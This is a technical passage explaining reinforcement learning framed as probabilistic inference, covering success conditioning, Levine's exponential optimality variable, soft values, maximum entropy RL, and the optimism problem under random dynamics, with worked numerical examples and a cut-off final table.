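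The successes alone also don't show which action is better. The same 270 and 135 successes could have come from 2,700 attempts with an action that works 10% of the time and 150 attempts with one that works 90% of the time. In that case, the action with more recorded successes is the worse one. The update still helps because it compares the recorded successes with the old policy. It cuts the worse action's share from 95% to 67%, which raises the success rate from 14% to 37%.

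A trajectory's success is also weak evidence about any single step in it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the usual method treats every action in a successful attempt as equally valid, including mistakes that the model later repaired. With enough data, the proportions of different steps among the successful attempts partly correct for this. A step that makes no difference to success keeps its old probability, and a harmful step becomes rarer but doesn't disappear.

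The successful attempts used to train Qwen3.5-9B came from a different model, Kimi K3. The proof compares Kimi K3 with a perfect imitator of those attempts. It doesn't guarantee that a much smaller model will match Kimi K3, or even that it will improve with training.

When attempts earn a range of scores, a designer may also choose what counts as a success, often by setting a threshold and keeping the attempts that exceed it. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* simulates this with 100 actions. One reliably scores about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often score close to 0 or 1. Fairly high thresholds select the reliable action and improve the average score by more than the exact method does. Very high thresholds favour the erratic actions, and the average score falls below that of the old policy.

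The paper also describes a way to keep the original goal by labeling each attempt a "success" with probability equal to its score. An attempt that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of the label. This would make the optimality variable observable, since somebody could look up each label. But the designer would assign each label at random based only on the score, so anyone who knew the score would learn nothing more about the attempt from the label.

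### Three successes, or one success counted three times

Suppose the agent with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 updates its policy after every 900 attempts. With average luck, this happens:

| Round | Attempts with the better action | Its successes | The other action's successes | Better action's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 270 | 135 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 90 | 0.800 |
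| 3 | 720 | 432 | 54 | 0.889 |

Each share describes a new batch of attempts. The agent doesn't count any success twice, because the second batch comes from a policy that already reflects the first.

A planner that knows the two probabilities can get the same numbers without any attempts by applying the rule three times. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give a general formula for the policy after n rounds. For a single decision, with q(a) as the probability that action a succeeds, it is

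πₙ(a) = π₀(a) × q(a)ⁿ / Σ π₀(b) × q(b)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all the actions b. After three rounds, the better action has probability 0.5 × 0.6³ / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.108 / 0.1215, or 0.889.

The same formula gives the probability that someone is using a particular method after we observe their successes. Suppose a technician tosses a coin to choose between two methods and uses the chosen one all day. One method works 60% of the time and the other 30%, independently on each attempt. A colleague who knows this, but not how the coin landed, should assign a probability of 0.667 that she is using the better method if her first attempt succeeds. That probability should rise to 0.8 after a second success and 0.889 after a third. For each action, n independent successes have probability q(a)ⁿ, so n rounds of the update are equivalent to conditioning on n such successes with the same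 action.

If the technician succeeds once and mentions it three times, the colleague's probability should stay at 0.667. Once he knows about the success, hearing about it again is certain whichever method she used, so the likelihoods are equal and the probabilities don't change. A planner that moves from 0.667 to 0.8 without a new attempt hasn't learned anything. If its probabilities were beliefs about what somebody did, it would be counting the same evidence twice. The repetition is still a legitimate way to find a good policy, because the planner's estimates of 0.6 and 0.3 are fixed and the action it increasingly favors is the better one.

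As the number of imagined successes n grows, the better action's probability approaches 1. Toussaint and colleagues note that repeating their soft update without re-evaluating the policy leads to the greedy update. In effect, the greedy update conditions on an unlimited number of imagined successes.

When an attempt involves several decisions, the later choices also improve from round to round, so an early action's chance of success changes. Brun and Sun's general formula replaces q(a)ⁿ with the product of the expected returns from each round. If the attempts end in success or failure, this product corresponds to one success under each of n different policies, which no single batch of attempts could contain. Brun and Sun write that with discounting or graded rewards, the new policy can no longer be interpreted as a conditional probability. Toussaint and Storkey's random horizon restores such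 an interpretation, but only by adding an imagined reward to the model.

Brun and Sun prove that repeated updates converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took, but convergence can be very slow. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, the probability of choosing the better one takes 230 rounds to rise from 50% to 99%, while a planner that knows both numbers could choose it immediately. For problems with many steps and discounting, as the required accuracy increases, their upper bound on the number of rounds also grows much faster than the bounds for value iteration and policy iteration. They suggest that slowness can help learners, because small changes keep learning stable and the agent keeps trying every action it started with.

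Repeating the update can make a learner overconfident if it reuses one small record. Suppose two actions both work 45% of the time, but in ten attempts with each, the first happens to succeed six times and the second three times. If the learner treats 0.6 and 0.3 as the true probabilities and repeats the update, its probability of choosing the first action rises to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889 in the first three rounds, and to 0.999 after ten. This preference comes entirely from three extra successes that happened by chance. If the learner made new attempts in each round, the policy would, on average, stay the same.

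## The exponential optimality variable in Levine's 2018 tutorial

Toussaint and Storkey preserved the sum of the rewards by grading a single step, picked at random. Levine grades every step and conditions on success at all of them. To make this work, he gives success a probability that is exponential in the reward:

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. A reward of 0 makes success at that step certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −3 gives it a probability of 0.05. Levine admits that the exponential may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", and defends it by the posterior it produces. He begins with deterministic dynamics, in which an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. When chance also affects the next state, the same calculation encourages reckless choices, so he has to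 modify it.

### Why the function is exponential

Given the states and actions, success at each step is independent of success at the others, so the probability of success at every step is the product of the probabilities at each step. Reinforcement learning ranks trajectories by the sum of their rewards. On a linear scale like Cooper's, the product can rank plans differently from the sum, as it did with the plan that scores 1 and then 0 and the plan that scores 0.4 twice.

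Suppose we want a function f, where f(r) is the probability of success at a step with reward r, such that the product depends only on the sum. For two steps, f(r₁) × f(r₂) must equal some function g of r₁ + r₂. Setting r₂ to 0 shows that g(r₁) = f(r₁) × f(0), and therefore

f(r₁) × f(r₂) = f(r₁ + r₂) × f(0)

Now divide both sides by f(0)² and write h(r) for f(r)/f(0). The condition becomes h(r₁) × h(r₂) = h(r₁ + r₂), so adding to the reward multiplies h. If one extra unit of reward multiplies h by k, two units multiply it by k² and half a unit multiplies it by √k. As long as a higher reward always makes success more probable, only an exponential function behaves this way for every reward. The general solution is

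f(r) = C × exp(r/α)

where the designer can choose any positive constants C and α. Levine's formula sets both to 1.

We subtract 1 from every score so that none is positive and the formula applies to both plans. The first plan now scores 0 and then −1, and the second scores −0.6 twice. Success at both steps has probability exp(−1), or 0.37, under the first plan and exp(−1.2), or 0.30, under the second. The product of the probabilities now ranks the plans in the same order as the sum of the scores.

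Toussaint (2009), in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*, had already defined a yes-or-no variable this way, using costs instead of negative rewards. He contrasted it with earlier variables whose probability is proportional to utility. He chose the exponential because engineers often use quadratic costs, such as squared distance from a target, and the exponential of a negative squared distance is a bell curve, which standard inference methods handle exactly.

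Rawat calls the exponential "a modeling assumption, not a derivation from first principles". This is right insofar as no task requires a designer to turn its rewards into probabilities of success at each step. But a designer who does so, and who wants only the total reward to matter, must use the exponential.

### Four trajectories

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, L and R, and then chooses once more. L costs 1 and leads to a choice between a reward of 0 and a reward of −2. R costs nothing but leads to two actions worth −3 each. If both actions have an action prior of one half at every choice, each of the four trajectories has a prior probability of one quarter. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

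P(trajectory | O = 1 at every step) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The equal priors cancel, which leaves:

| Trajectory | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then 0 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.711 |
| L, then −2 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| R, then the first −3 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.096 |
| R, then the second −3 | −3 | 0.050 | 0.096 |

Adding the first two rows gives L a posterior probability of 0.81. The trajectory with the highest total reward is also the most probable, and a trajectory's probability is divided by e for each unit its reward is below that maximum.

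Listing every trajectory is impractical in longer problems. With two actions and 30 steps, there are more than a billion. Levine instead uses backward messages, a standard technique for models in which each state depends only on the one before. The message β(s, a) is the probability that the present step and all later steps are optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s. The calculation starts at the last step and works back. In the example:

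β(L) = exp(−1) × [½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−2)] = 0.368 × 0.568 ≈ 0.209

β(R) = exp(0) × [½ exp(−3) + ½ exp(−3)] = 1 × 0.050 ≈ 0.050

The first factor in each line is the probability that the first step is optimal, and the bracket is the probability that the second step is optimal, averaged over the action priors. The priors for L and R are equal, so the posterior for L is 0.209 / (0.209 + 0.050) = 0.81, which matches the table. Given the present state, messages from earlier steps would not change this posterior.

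### Soft values

The method looks more like ordinary reinforcement learning after taking logarithms. Levine writes Q(s, a) for the logarithm of β(s, a), and V(s) for the logarithm of the probability that all the steps from state s onward are optimal. With p(a | s) as the action prior and s′ as the next state, the whole procedure is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ p(a | s) exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = p(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

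where the sum runs over the actions. The first line is also part of Bellman's dynamic programming, where the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Bellman's method then sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a), because it assumes that the agent will take the best action. The second line instead gives a "soft" maximum, which allows for some probability of worse actions.

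In the state after L, for example, the available rewards are 0 and −2. Their average is −1 and their maximum is 0, while the soft value is the logarithm of 0.568, or −0.57. L therefore has a soft value of −1.57, compared with −1 in ordinary dynamic programming. R has a value of −3 under both methods. Under the policy in the third line, the agent chooses L with probability 0.81 and, after L, chooses the reward of 0 with probability 0.88.

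Levine omits the equal action priors from his formula for V. This omission adds the logarithm of the number of actions to the value at each step, but it doesn't change the policy if every state offers the same number of actions. As the differences between rewards grow, the best action dominates the sum, and the soft maximum gets closer to an ordinary maximum.

### Reward plus entropy

An agent that follows this policy earns an expected total of −1.58 in the example, although it could earn −1 by always choosing L and then the reward of 0. Levine shows that the policy maximizes expected reward plus entropy, rather than expected reward alone. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choices are, and for a distribution q it is −Σ q log q. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and 0.69 for one that decides by tossing a coin.

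The proof is short when the dynamics are deterministic and the action priors are equal. Let R(τ) be the total reward of trajectory τ, and let Z be the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all trajectories, which is 0.517 in the example. The posterior is p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z. If some policy produces each trajectory with probability q(τ), its KL divergence from the posterior is

Σ q(τ) log(q(τ) / p(τ)) = Σ q(τ) log q(τ) − Σ q(τ) R(τ) + log Z

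The first term on the right is minus the entropy and the second is minus the expected reward, so

expected reward + entropy = log Z − KL divergence from the posterior

The term log Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when the policy reproduces the posterior exactly.

Here is how three policies score in the example:

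| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L, then 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Every choice at random | −2.50 | 1.39 | −1.11 |
| Posterior given O = 1 | −1.58 | 0.92 | −0.66 |

Researchers call this objective maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The original task did not reward unpredictability. The entropy term appears because the method takes a distribution that sensibly describes what an agent probably did and uses it as a policy. The commuter who chose roads according to the posterior missed trains for the same reason.

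### Earlier routes to the same mathematics

Levine's tutorial brings together work that other researchers had done for different purposes. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables and computes their probabilities given that the agent reaches a goal within a set number of steps. Someone could later check whether the agent reached the goal, but no one can check the value of O. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* describes goals of this kind as "mental observations" of future events. Its example is a person who walks past an advertisement for ice cream, imagines eating one, and fills in the steps between the present and that imagined event.

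Engineers had known since Kalman's work half a century earlier that, for a simple class of systems, controlling a system and estimating its state from noisy measurements lead to matching equations. In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Todorov extended this match to many more systems by relating costs to probabilities. The probability of a particular series of future measurements from a given state is proportional to the exponential of minus the lowest cost that a controller can expect from that state onward.

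In one version of Todorov's result, each measurement is either 0 or 1, and the theorem assumes that all of them are 0. The cost of a state is the negative logarithm of the probability of measuring 0 there, so Todorov's 0 has the same role as Levine's O = 1.

The match also requires a control problem in which the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between those probabilities and the ones the system would follow if left alone. Under these conditions, a formula gives the best action, so the controller doesn't need to search through the possible ones. Todorov concludes that only some control problems have an equivalent estimation problem.

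In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed that solving Todorov's problems amounts to minimizing a KL divergence, so approximate inference methods could compute approximate controls. They tried this on a block-stacking task and a cooperative game, including cases too complex for exact computation. Toussaint's robotics paper from the same year contributed the yes-or-no variable with probability exp(−cost) at every step.

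Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, started from the opposite problem of predicting decisions from examples of past behavior. They looked for the most random policy that matches the examples on average in certain measured features, such as how often an agent visits each kind of place. Their derivation contains no optimality variable, but the solution uses the same soft values. Replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary one turns the solution into value iteration.

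### A probability with an arbitrary size

The formula P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r) gives a probability only if the reward is zero or negative. A reward of 1 would make success 272% probable and failure −172% probable. Levine points out that subtracting the maximum reward from every reward fixes this. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* also subtracts a constant to keep the probability at most one, and notes that this shifts all the values at a given step equally.

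The designer could equally well subtract a larger constant. In the example with L and R, the probability of success at both steps, before the agent's actions are known, is 0.129. If we subtract 5 from every reward, it falls to about 0.000006. Each trajectory's weight shrinks by the same factor, exp(−10), so L still has a posterior of 0.81. The designer can therefore make success as improbable as she likes without changing the agent's actions.

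The constant cancels only if every trajectory has the same number of steps. Suppose one route ends after a single step with a reward of 1, and another takes three steps with a reward of 1 each. The long route has the higher total, 3 against 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the long route's total to −3 and the short route's to −1, so the short route now ranks higher. The designer can prevent this by adding two idle steps with a reward of 0 to the end of the short route and subtracting 2 from those rewards as well. The short route's total is then −5, and the long route is ahead by 2, as before.

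The irrelevance of the constant doesn't by itself set O apart from real evidence, which also affects a posterior only through ratios of likelihoods. If the commuter caught her train on 6% of main-road days and 9% of back-road days, instead of 60% and 90%, hearing that she had caught it would favor the back road just as strongly. But we could find out which pair of figures was right by recording her journeys for a few weeks, while no number of attempts at the L-and-R task could show whether success has a probability of 0.129 or 0.000006.

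Levine never uses the case O = 0. In the example, R has a reward of 0 at the first step, so that step is certain to be "optimal". If O = 0 at both steps, the agent must therefore have chosen L, even though L is the better action. Subtracting 5 from every reward leaves the task unchanged, but the same calculation then gives L a probability of only 50%, so we can't learn anything useful from these figures about an agent that did badly.

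### Removing the variable

Because the calculation uses only O = 1, we can leave O out. In the version Levine describes, each state-action pair has a weight of exp(r). We multiply the weights along a trajectory, then divide by the sum of these products over all trajectories. The products are already in the third column of the trajectory table.

Weights, unlike probabilities, can exceed one, so this version also works with positive rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in the example gives the best trajectory a weight of about 8,100 and each of the others about 1,100, but leaves the posteriors unchanged. Levine calls the choice between the two versions "simply a notational convenience" and keeps O because it makes the derivations clearer. With O, each backward message is the probability of future success rather than just a total of weights.

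Levine credits the version without O to Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Levine describes this version as a conditional random field, a type of model that researchers in language processing use to score whole sequences at once. In a 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues draw the problem as an influence diagram and keep its utility nodes, but interpret the utilities "as potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions". A potential is a score that becomes a weight when exponentiated, and it doesn't need to be a probability.

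*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2010) reaches the same conclusion about its own success variables. These variables are "observed" only in the sense that the researchers want to know which actions fit a completed task, and the paper calls the observation of success "assumed". Rawlik and his colleagues note that they could have left the variables out, but found them helpful in developing the theory.

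*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* contrasts both versions with training on recorded successes, which leaves out the failures. Levine's method keeps every trajectory that the action prior allows, even the bad ones, and weights each one according to its total reward.

### Temperature and the action prior

The constant α in the general solution is the temperature, a positive number that divides the reward before we exponentiate it. At a low temperature, differences in reward count for more, and at a high temperature the policy stays closer to the action prior. For the task with L and R:

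| Temperature | Probability of L | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | −2.34 |
| 1 | 0.81 | −1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | −1.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.9999 | −1.00 |

Levine shows that dividing the reward by a temperature α is equivalent to maximizing the expected original reward plus α times the policy's entropy. As α approaches zero, the entropy term disappears and the policy approaches the ordinary optimal control policy. A temperature of one half is equivalent to conditioning on two independent successes at every step, since exp(2r) is exp(r) multiplied by itself.

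Dividing every reward by α has the same effect as setting a temperature, so the units of the reward matter. In expected utility theory, switching from dollars to cents multiplies every utility by 100 but doesn't change anyone's choices. In Levine's method, the same switch makes the policy much less random unless the temperature is also multiplied by 100. The temperature controls how much reward the agent gives up for randomness, and no fact about the environment determines what it should be.

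The action prior is adjustable in a similar way. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 for L and 0.9 for R. The posterior for L is then

0.1 × 0.209 / (0.1 × 0.209 + 0.9 × 0.050) ≈ 0.32

and the agent usually takes the worse action. We get the same policy if we keep equal priors and add log 0.1, or −2.30, to the reward for L, and log 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward for R. This works because p(a | s) × exp(r) equals exp(r + log p(a | s)). Levine therefore loses no generality by assuming equal priors, as any other prior can go into the reward.

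The conversion also works in the other direction. In his robotics paper, Toussaint turns a quadratic cost on strong motor commands into a bell-curve prior that makes such commands improbable. This prior expresses a cost, rather than habits as in the commuter example. Someone who knows only the final policy can't tell whether the designer meant to penalize strong commands or considered them unusual.

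When the prior over actions is not uniform, the agent maximizes reward minus the KL divergence between its policy and the prior, instead of reward plus entropy. This objective penalizes departures from the prior rather than predictability. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* states the objective in this form. With a uniform prior, the two objectives differ only by a constant.

### What the device has been useful for

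The best-known algorithm based on this mathematics is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018. It is for problems with too many states and actions to list, such as controlling a robot's joints. Rawat describes its parts. Two neural networks, the critics, estimate the value of each action, which reduces the risk of overestimating it, and a third network, the actor, represents the policy. The value of a state in this algorithm is the average over the policy's actions of

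Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s)

The second term is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it rewards the agent for varying its behavior. The agent therefore explores without a separate exploration rule. It can also learn from stored experience collected under earlier policies, and Rawat credits it with state-of-the-art data efficiency on standard continuous-control tests. The optimality variable O does not appear in any of the equations that the program computes.

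Other algorithms fit the same scheme. With few states, a program can calculate the messages exactly, which gives a soft version of value iteration. Soft Q-learning fits one network to the action values and derives the policy from them. Rawat also notes that economists were already using the same formulas. The policy matches a standard model of how consumers choose between products, and the soft value is what McFadden called the social surplus function in 1978.

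Rawat lists several drawbacks. At any temperature above zero, the policy is not the best one for the original reward. The entropy bonus spreads the agent's actions around but doesn't direct it towards the states it knows least about. The agent also has some chance of taking disastrous actions. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between rewards of 0 and −10 will take the −10 about once in 22,000 choices, which could be too often for a machine that makes many choices a second. Rawat finds the benefits clearest in robotics and continuous control. In Atari games and Go, where programs have perfect simulators and exact rewards, the leading algorithms did not use this formulation.

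Toussaint's experiments show the benefit of treating control as inference when a problem can't be solved exactly. He simulated a humanoid robot with 39 degrees of freedom, which had to touch a target with its finger while keeping its balance and avoiding obstacles. In one scenario, its hand started below a table and had to move around the edge. Toussaint compared his inference algorithm with iLQG, an established method that repeatedly approximates the problem by a simpler one. Across four settings with ten random targets each, one version of his algorithm averaged 2.2 to 3.2 seconds, while iLQG averaged 4.2 to 6.0 seconds. The final costs were the same to two decimal places. Part of the advantage came from forward messages, which estimate the states the robot is likely to pass through and have no counterpart in the classical method.

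The formulas can also help us infer what an agent wants from its actions. Suppose we think L is equally likely to cost an agent 1 or 4. An agent that follows the soft policy chooses L with probability 0.81 if it costs 1, and 0.17 if it costs 4. Seeing the agent choose L should raise our probability for the lower cost from 50% to 82%, while seeing it choose R instead should reduce that probability to 19%. A model in which agents always take the best action would rule out the lower cost after one choice of R, even if that choice was a mistake.

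Ziebart and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated helicopter. They generated five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller's actions, and tried to recover a cost function from them. An earlier method performed poorly because no cost function makes flawed flying optimal. The controller they derived with maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, as their theory guarantees for this type of cost. In this use of the method, the researcher observes the demonstrator's actions, which are evidence about the reward on the assumption that the demonstrator tends to choose well.

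In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) keeps the optimality variable but replaces the exponential with a sigmoid. The probability of O = 1 becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−r)), which lies between 0 and 1 for any reward r. The paper studies choices between options whose average payoffs drift over time, where the agent's observations of those payoffs are noisy. Piray uses the sigmoid to derive a formula for the bonus an agent should give an option in order to learn about it. The bonus grows when payoffs drift faster and shrinks when observations are noisier. In simulations, the formula did as well as or better than the standard exploration methods.

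A sigmoid removes the need to keep rewards negative, but it lacks two properties that single out the exponential. First, the probability of success at every step no longer depends only on the sum of the rewards. Rewards of 1 and −1 give a probability of 0.20, while two rewards of 0 give 0.25. Second, adding a constant to every reward changes the posterior over actions. With equal priors, an action with reward 1 has a posterior of 0.59 against an action with reward 0, and this falls to 0.501 if we add 5 to both rewards. The exponential gives 0.73 in both cases.

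*Follow the Winners* (2026) makes a different change, in a method for further training an existing model with rewards. It samples a set of attempts and weights them by their rank within the set, using a polynomial instead of an exponential. Adding 5 to every reward or converting the rewards from dollars to cents leaves the ranking, and therefore the weights, the same.

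## A risky choice where conditioning on success misleads

With deterministic dynamics and equal action priors, the trajectory with the highest total reward is also the most probable one given success. This may not hold when the dynamics are random. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The choice itself has a reward of 0, so the total reward is the reward of the next state. The safe action always leads to a state with a reward of −3. The risky action leads to a state with a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and a state with a reward of −10 with probability 0.9. Its expected reward is −9, so an agent maximizing expected reward should choose the safe action.

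Conditioning on O = 1 at both steps, with equal priors, favors the gamble:

P(O = 1 | safe) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.0498

P(O = 1 | risky) = 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.1000

P(risky | O = 1) = 0.1000 / (0.1000 + 0.0498) ≈ 0.67

An agent that acts on this posterior earns −7.0 on average. It would earn −6 by tossing a coin, which is its action prior, and −3 by always choosing the safe action, so conditioning on success has lowered its average return.

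The posterior also covers what happens after the action. Given the risky action and O = 1, the good outcome has probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−10)), or 0.9996, although its true probability is 0.1. This overestimate is the optimism problem. If the agent uses the posterior to forecast its own reward, it expects −1.0, which is 6 more than it will get on average.

### The price of good luck

When chance affects the next state, the exact calculation gives an action the soft value

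Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over next states under the true dynamics. In the gamble, V(s′) is 0 or −10 after the risky action and −3 after the safe one. The risky action therefore has a value of log 0.1000, or −2.30, which beats −3. Ordinary dynamic programming uses E[V(s′)] instead, which is −9.

The misleading result comes from taking the exponential before the average. The exponential of −10 is about 0.00005, so the bad outcome adds almost nothing to the average, and making it worse would barely change that. If the bad outcome had a reward of −1,000, the risky action's expected reward would fall to −900, but its soft value would still be −2.30 and its posterior would still be 0.67. Cooper's linear scale avoids this problem for a single value node. With the original rewards, it gives the safe action a probability of 0.7 and the risky action a probability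 of 0.1.

Levine explains the optimism as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, at a penalty for departing from the true ones. A standard identity makes this precise:

log E[exp(V)] = the maximum over q of (average of V under q − KL divergence of q from the true dynamics)

Here q is any distribution over the next states. In the gamble, the best q makes the good outcome almost certain. The penalty for raising its probability from 0.1 to nearly 1 is log(1/0.1), or 2.30, whereas the safe action has a penalty of 3. The calculation therefore favors the gamble, because it treats the odds as something the agent can change for a smaller penalty than that of the safe action. It would favor the safe action only if the good outcome had a probability below about 0.05.

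*Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, by Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, demonstrates the same effect in a simulated maze with a cliff. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and stepping into a trap subtracts 5. In six of the squares, wind has a 35% chance of pushing the agent left and a 35% chance of pushing it down. The agent that follows the exact posterior falls off the cliff more often than it predicts, because it assumes the wind will be favorable.

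### Temperature and the attitude to risk

At temperature α, the risky action's value in units of reward is α log E[exp(V/α)]. For the gamble:

| Temperature | Value of the risky action | Its probability given O = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.15 | 0.98 |
| 1 | −2.30 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −4.49 | 0.32 |
| 5 | −7.53 | 0.29 |
| 20 | −8.74 | 0.43 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the value approaches 0, the reward of the best possible outcome, however improbable. It approaches the true average of −9 as the temperature rises. The safe action is more probable than the risky one above a temperature of about 1.3. At very high temperatures, the risky action's probability rises back towards one half, because the agent then follows its action prior regardless of the rewards.

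Lowering the temperature here brings the policy closer to the worst one, whereas in the earlier deterministic task with L and R it brought the policy closer to the best one. The temperature controls both how randomly the agent chooses and how strongly it favors risk. No temperature makes the agent cautious, because the value it assigns to a gamble is never below the gamble's average payoff.

### Levine's correction

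Levine removes the optimism by holding the dynamics at their true values and letting only the policy vary. Let x be the probability of the risky action. The agent can then bring about only distributions of this form:

P(risky, good outcome) = 0.1x

P(risky, bad outcome) = 0.9x

P(safe) = 1 − x

The next step is to find the x for which this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the exact posterior. Both distributions include the true dynamics as a factor, which cancels when we divide one by the other. As in the deterministic case, what remains, apart from a constant, is

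KL divergence = −(expected reward + entropy of the policy)

Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing −9x − 3(1 − x) plus the entropy, and the solution is

x = exp(−9) / (exp(−9) + exp(−3)) ≈ 0.0025

The agent now earns −3.01 on average. Lowering the temperature now makes the risky action less likely, as intended. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability falls to about 0.000006.

For longer problems, Levine shows that the same minimization changes one line of the procedure for soft values:

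Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The formulas for V and the policy do not change. Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms average over next states this way, and *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (October 2026) still uses Levine's correction.

The direction of the KL divergence matters as much as the fixed dynamics. The divergence averages over the outcomes the agent would produce. An agent that gambles gets the bad outcome 90% of the time, and the posterior gives that outcome a probability of only 0.0003, so the divergence is large. If we swapped the two distributions and averaged over the posterior instead, the best x would again be 0.67, even with the dynamics held fixed, because the bad outcome would have almost no weight in the average.

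### What the correction gives up

Levine describes his procedure as structured variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. In the gamble, the KL divergence between the approximation and the exact posterior is 1.10, and no policy can reduce it while the dice stay fair. Levine calls the departure from standard probabilistic models "perhaps a bit unsatisfying".

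Arriojas and colleagues object that fixing the dynamics is inconsistent with unconstrained Bayesian inference. They instead apply exact inference to a different problem, whose dynamics make good outcomes just unlikely enough to cancel the optimism caused by conditioning on success. For our gamble, the planner's model must give the good outcome a probability of about 0.000005, which conditioning on success raises to the true value of 0.1. The planner must also add 0.89 to the reward for the risky action, which brings its soft value to −9 and its posterior probability to 0.0025. A designer can subtract the same constant from both actions' rewards to keep the probabilities of success at or below one.

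This is exact Bayesian inference, but in a model that the designer knows to be false. The required pessimism depends on the values of the next states, so in a longer problem the planner must solve for the false dynamics and the values together. Arriojas and colleagues prove that the resulting policy matches the one that fixed dynamics would give. Their method therefore changes how we describe and compute the corrected policy, but the agent behaves as it would under Levine's correction.

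### Planning as a separate type of inference

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several calculations. Marginal inference sums over all trajectories, as conditioning on O = 1 does. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over random outcomes.

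All of these maximize an average log weight plus an entropy term, and differ only in which entropy they count:

| Type of inference | Entropy counted at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Next state and action together, given the present state |
| Planning | Next state only, given the present state and action |
| Marginal MAP | As for marginal, minus the entropy of the whole action sequence |
| MAP | None |

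Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the planning row, which matches none of the standard types, gives the best policy for an exponential utility. This row leaves out the entropy of the actions, so the agent is not rewarded for choosing at random. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) has since rewritten this as an entropy correction for active inference, a theory that also treats choosing actions as inference.

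The new weighting does not cure the optimism by itself. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues include a risk parameter, λ, and with λ = 1 their planner would take the risky action in our gamble every time, since −2.30 is more than −3. They also allow a bonus for entropy, and their general objective, up to a constant, is

expected reward + α × entropy of the policy − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the true dynamics

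This formula separates two things that the temperature controls together. The number α sets how randomly the agent acts, and 1/λ sets the penalty for assuming dynamics that differ from the true ones. Exact conditioning at temperature α fixes 1/λ at α. Levine's correction keeps α and lets λ approach zero, so the penalty becomes infinite and the agent has to use the true dynamics. Setting α to zero as well gives ordinary planning.

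Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small random problems and scored the randomness of each one's dynamics from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (completely random). In highly random problems, their algorithm, value belief propagation, beat all the other types of inference, including those computed exactly, even though it only approximates planning inference. When the dynamics were close to deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. The reward in these problems was all or nothing and came at the last step, so the policy most likely to succeed is best at every value of λ. The results are therefore weak evidence about gambles like ours. They mainly show how much worse an agent does when it plans as though it could not react to events.

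Another task isolates that loss. The agent could give up some reward to make its surroundings easier to handle with a fixed plan. Value belief propagation did not make this trade and earned a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP, which plans as if it had to commit to its actions in advance, made the trade and earned 0.33.

The algorithm also did well on six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition. It was competitive with the best existing methods on the four that were nearly deterministic. On the other two, which scored 0.18 and 0.23 for randomness, it clearly outperformed the strongest marginal MAP planner. None of the six was random enough to show the large advantage it had on the generated problems.

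### Choosing the attitude to risk

Some designers want an agent that seeks or avoids risk. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, keep Levine's fixed dynamics but replace the KL divergence with a family of measures that includes it. A parameter η picks the member of the family. When costs vary only a little, the agent minimizes roughly the average cost plus η/2 times its variance, where the cost includes a term for the randomness of the policy. At a temperature of 1, the gamble comes out as follows:

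| η | Value of the risky action | Probability of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching −1 | −2.30 | 0.67 |
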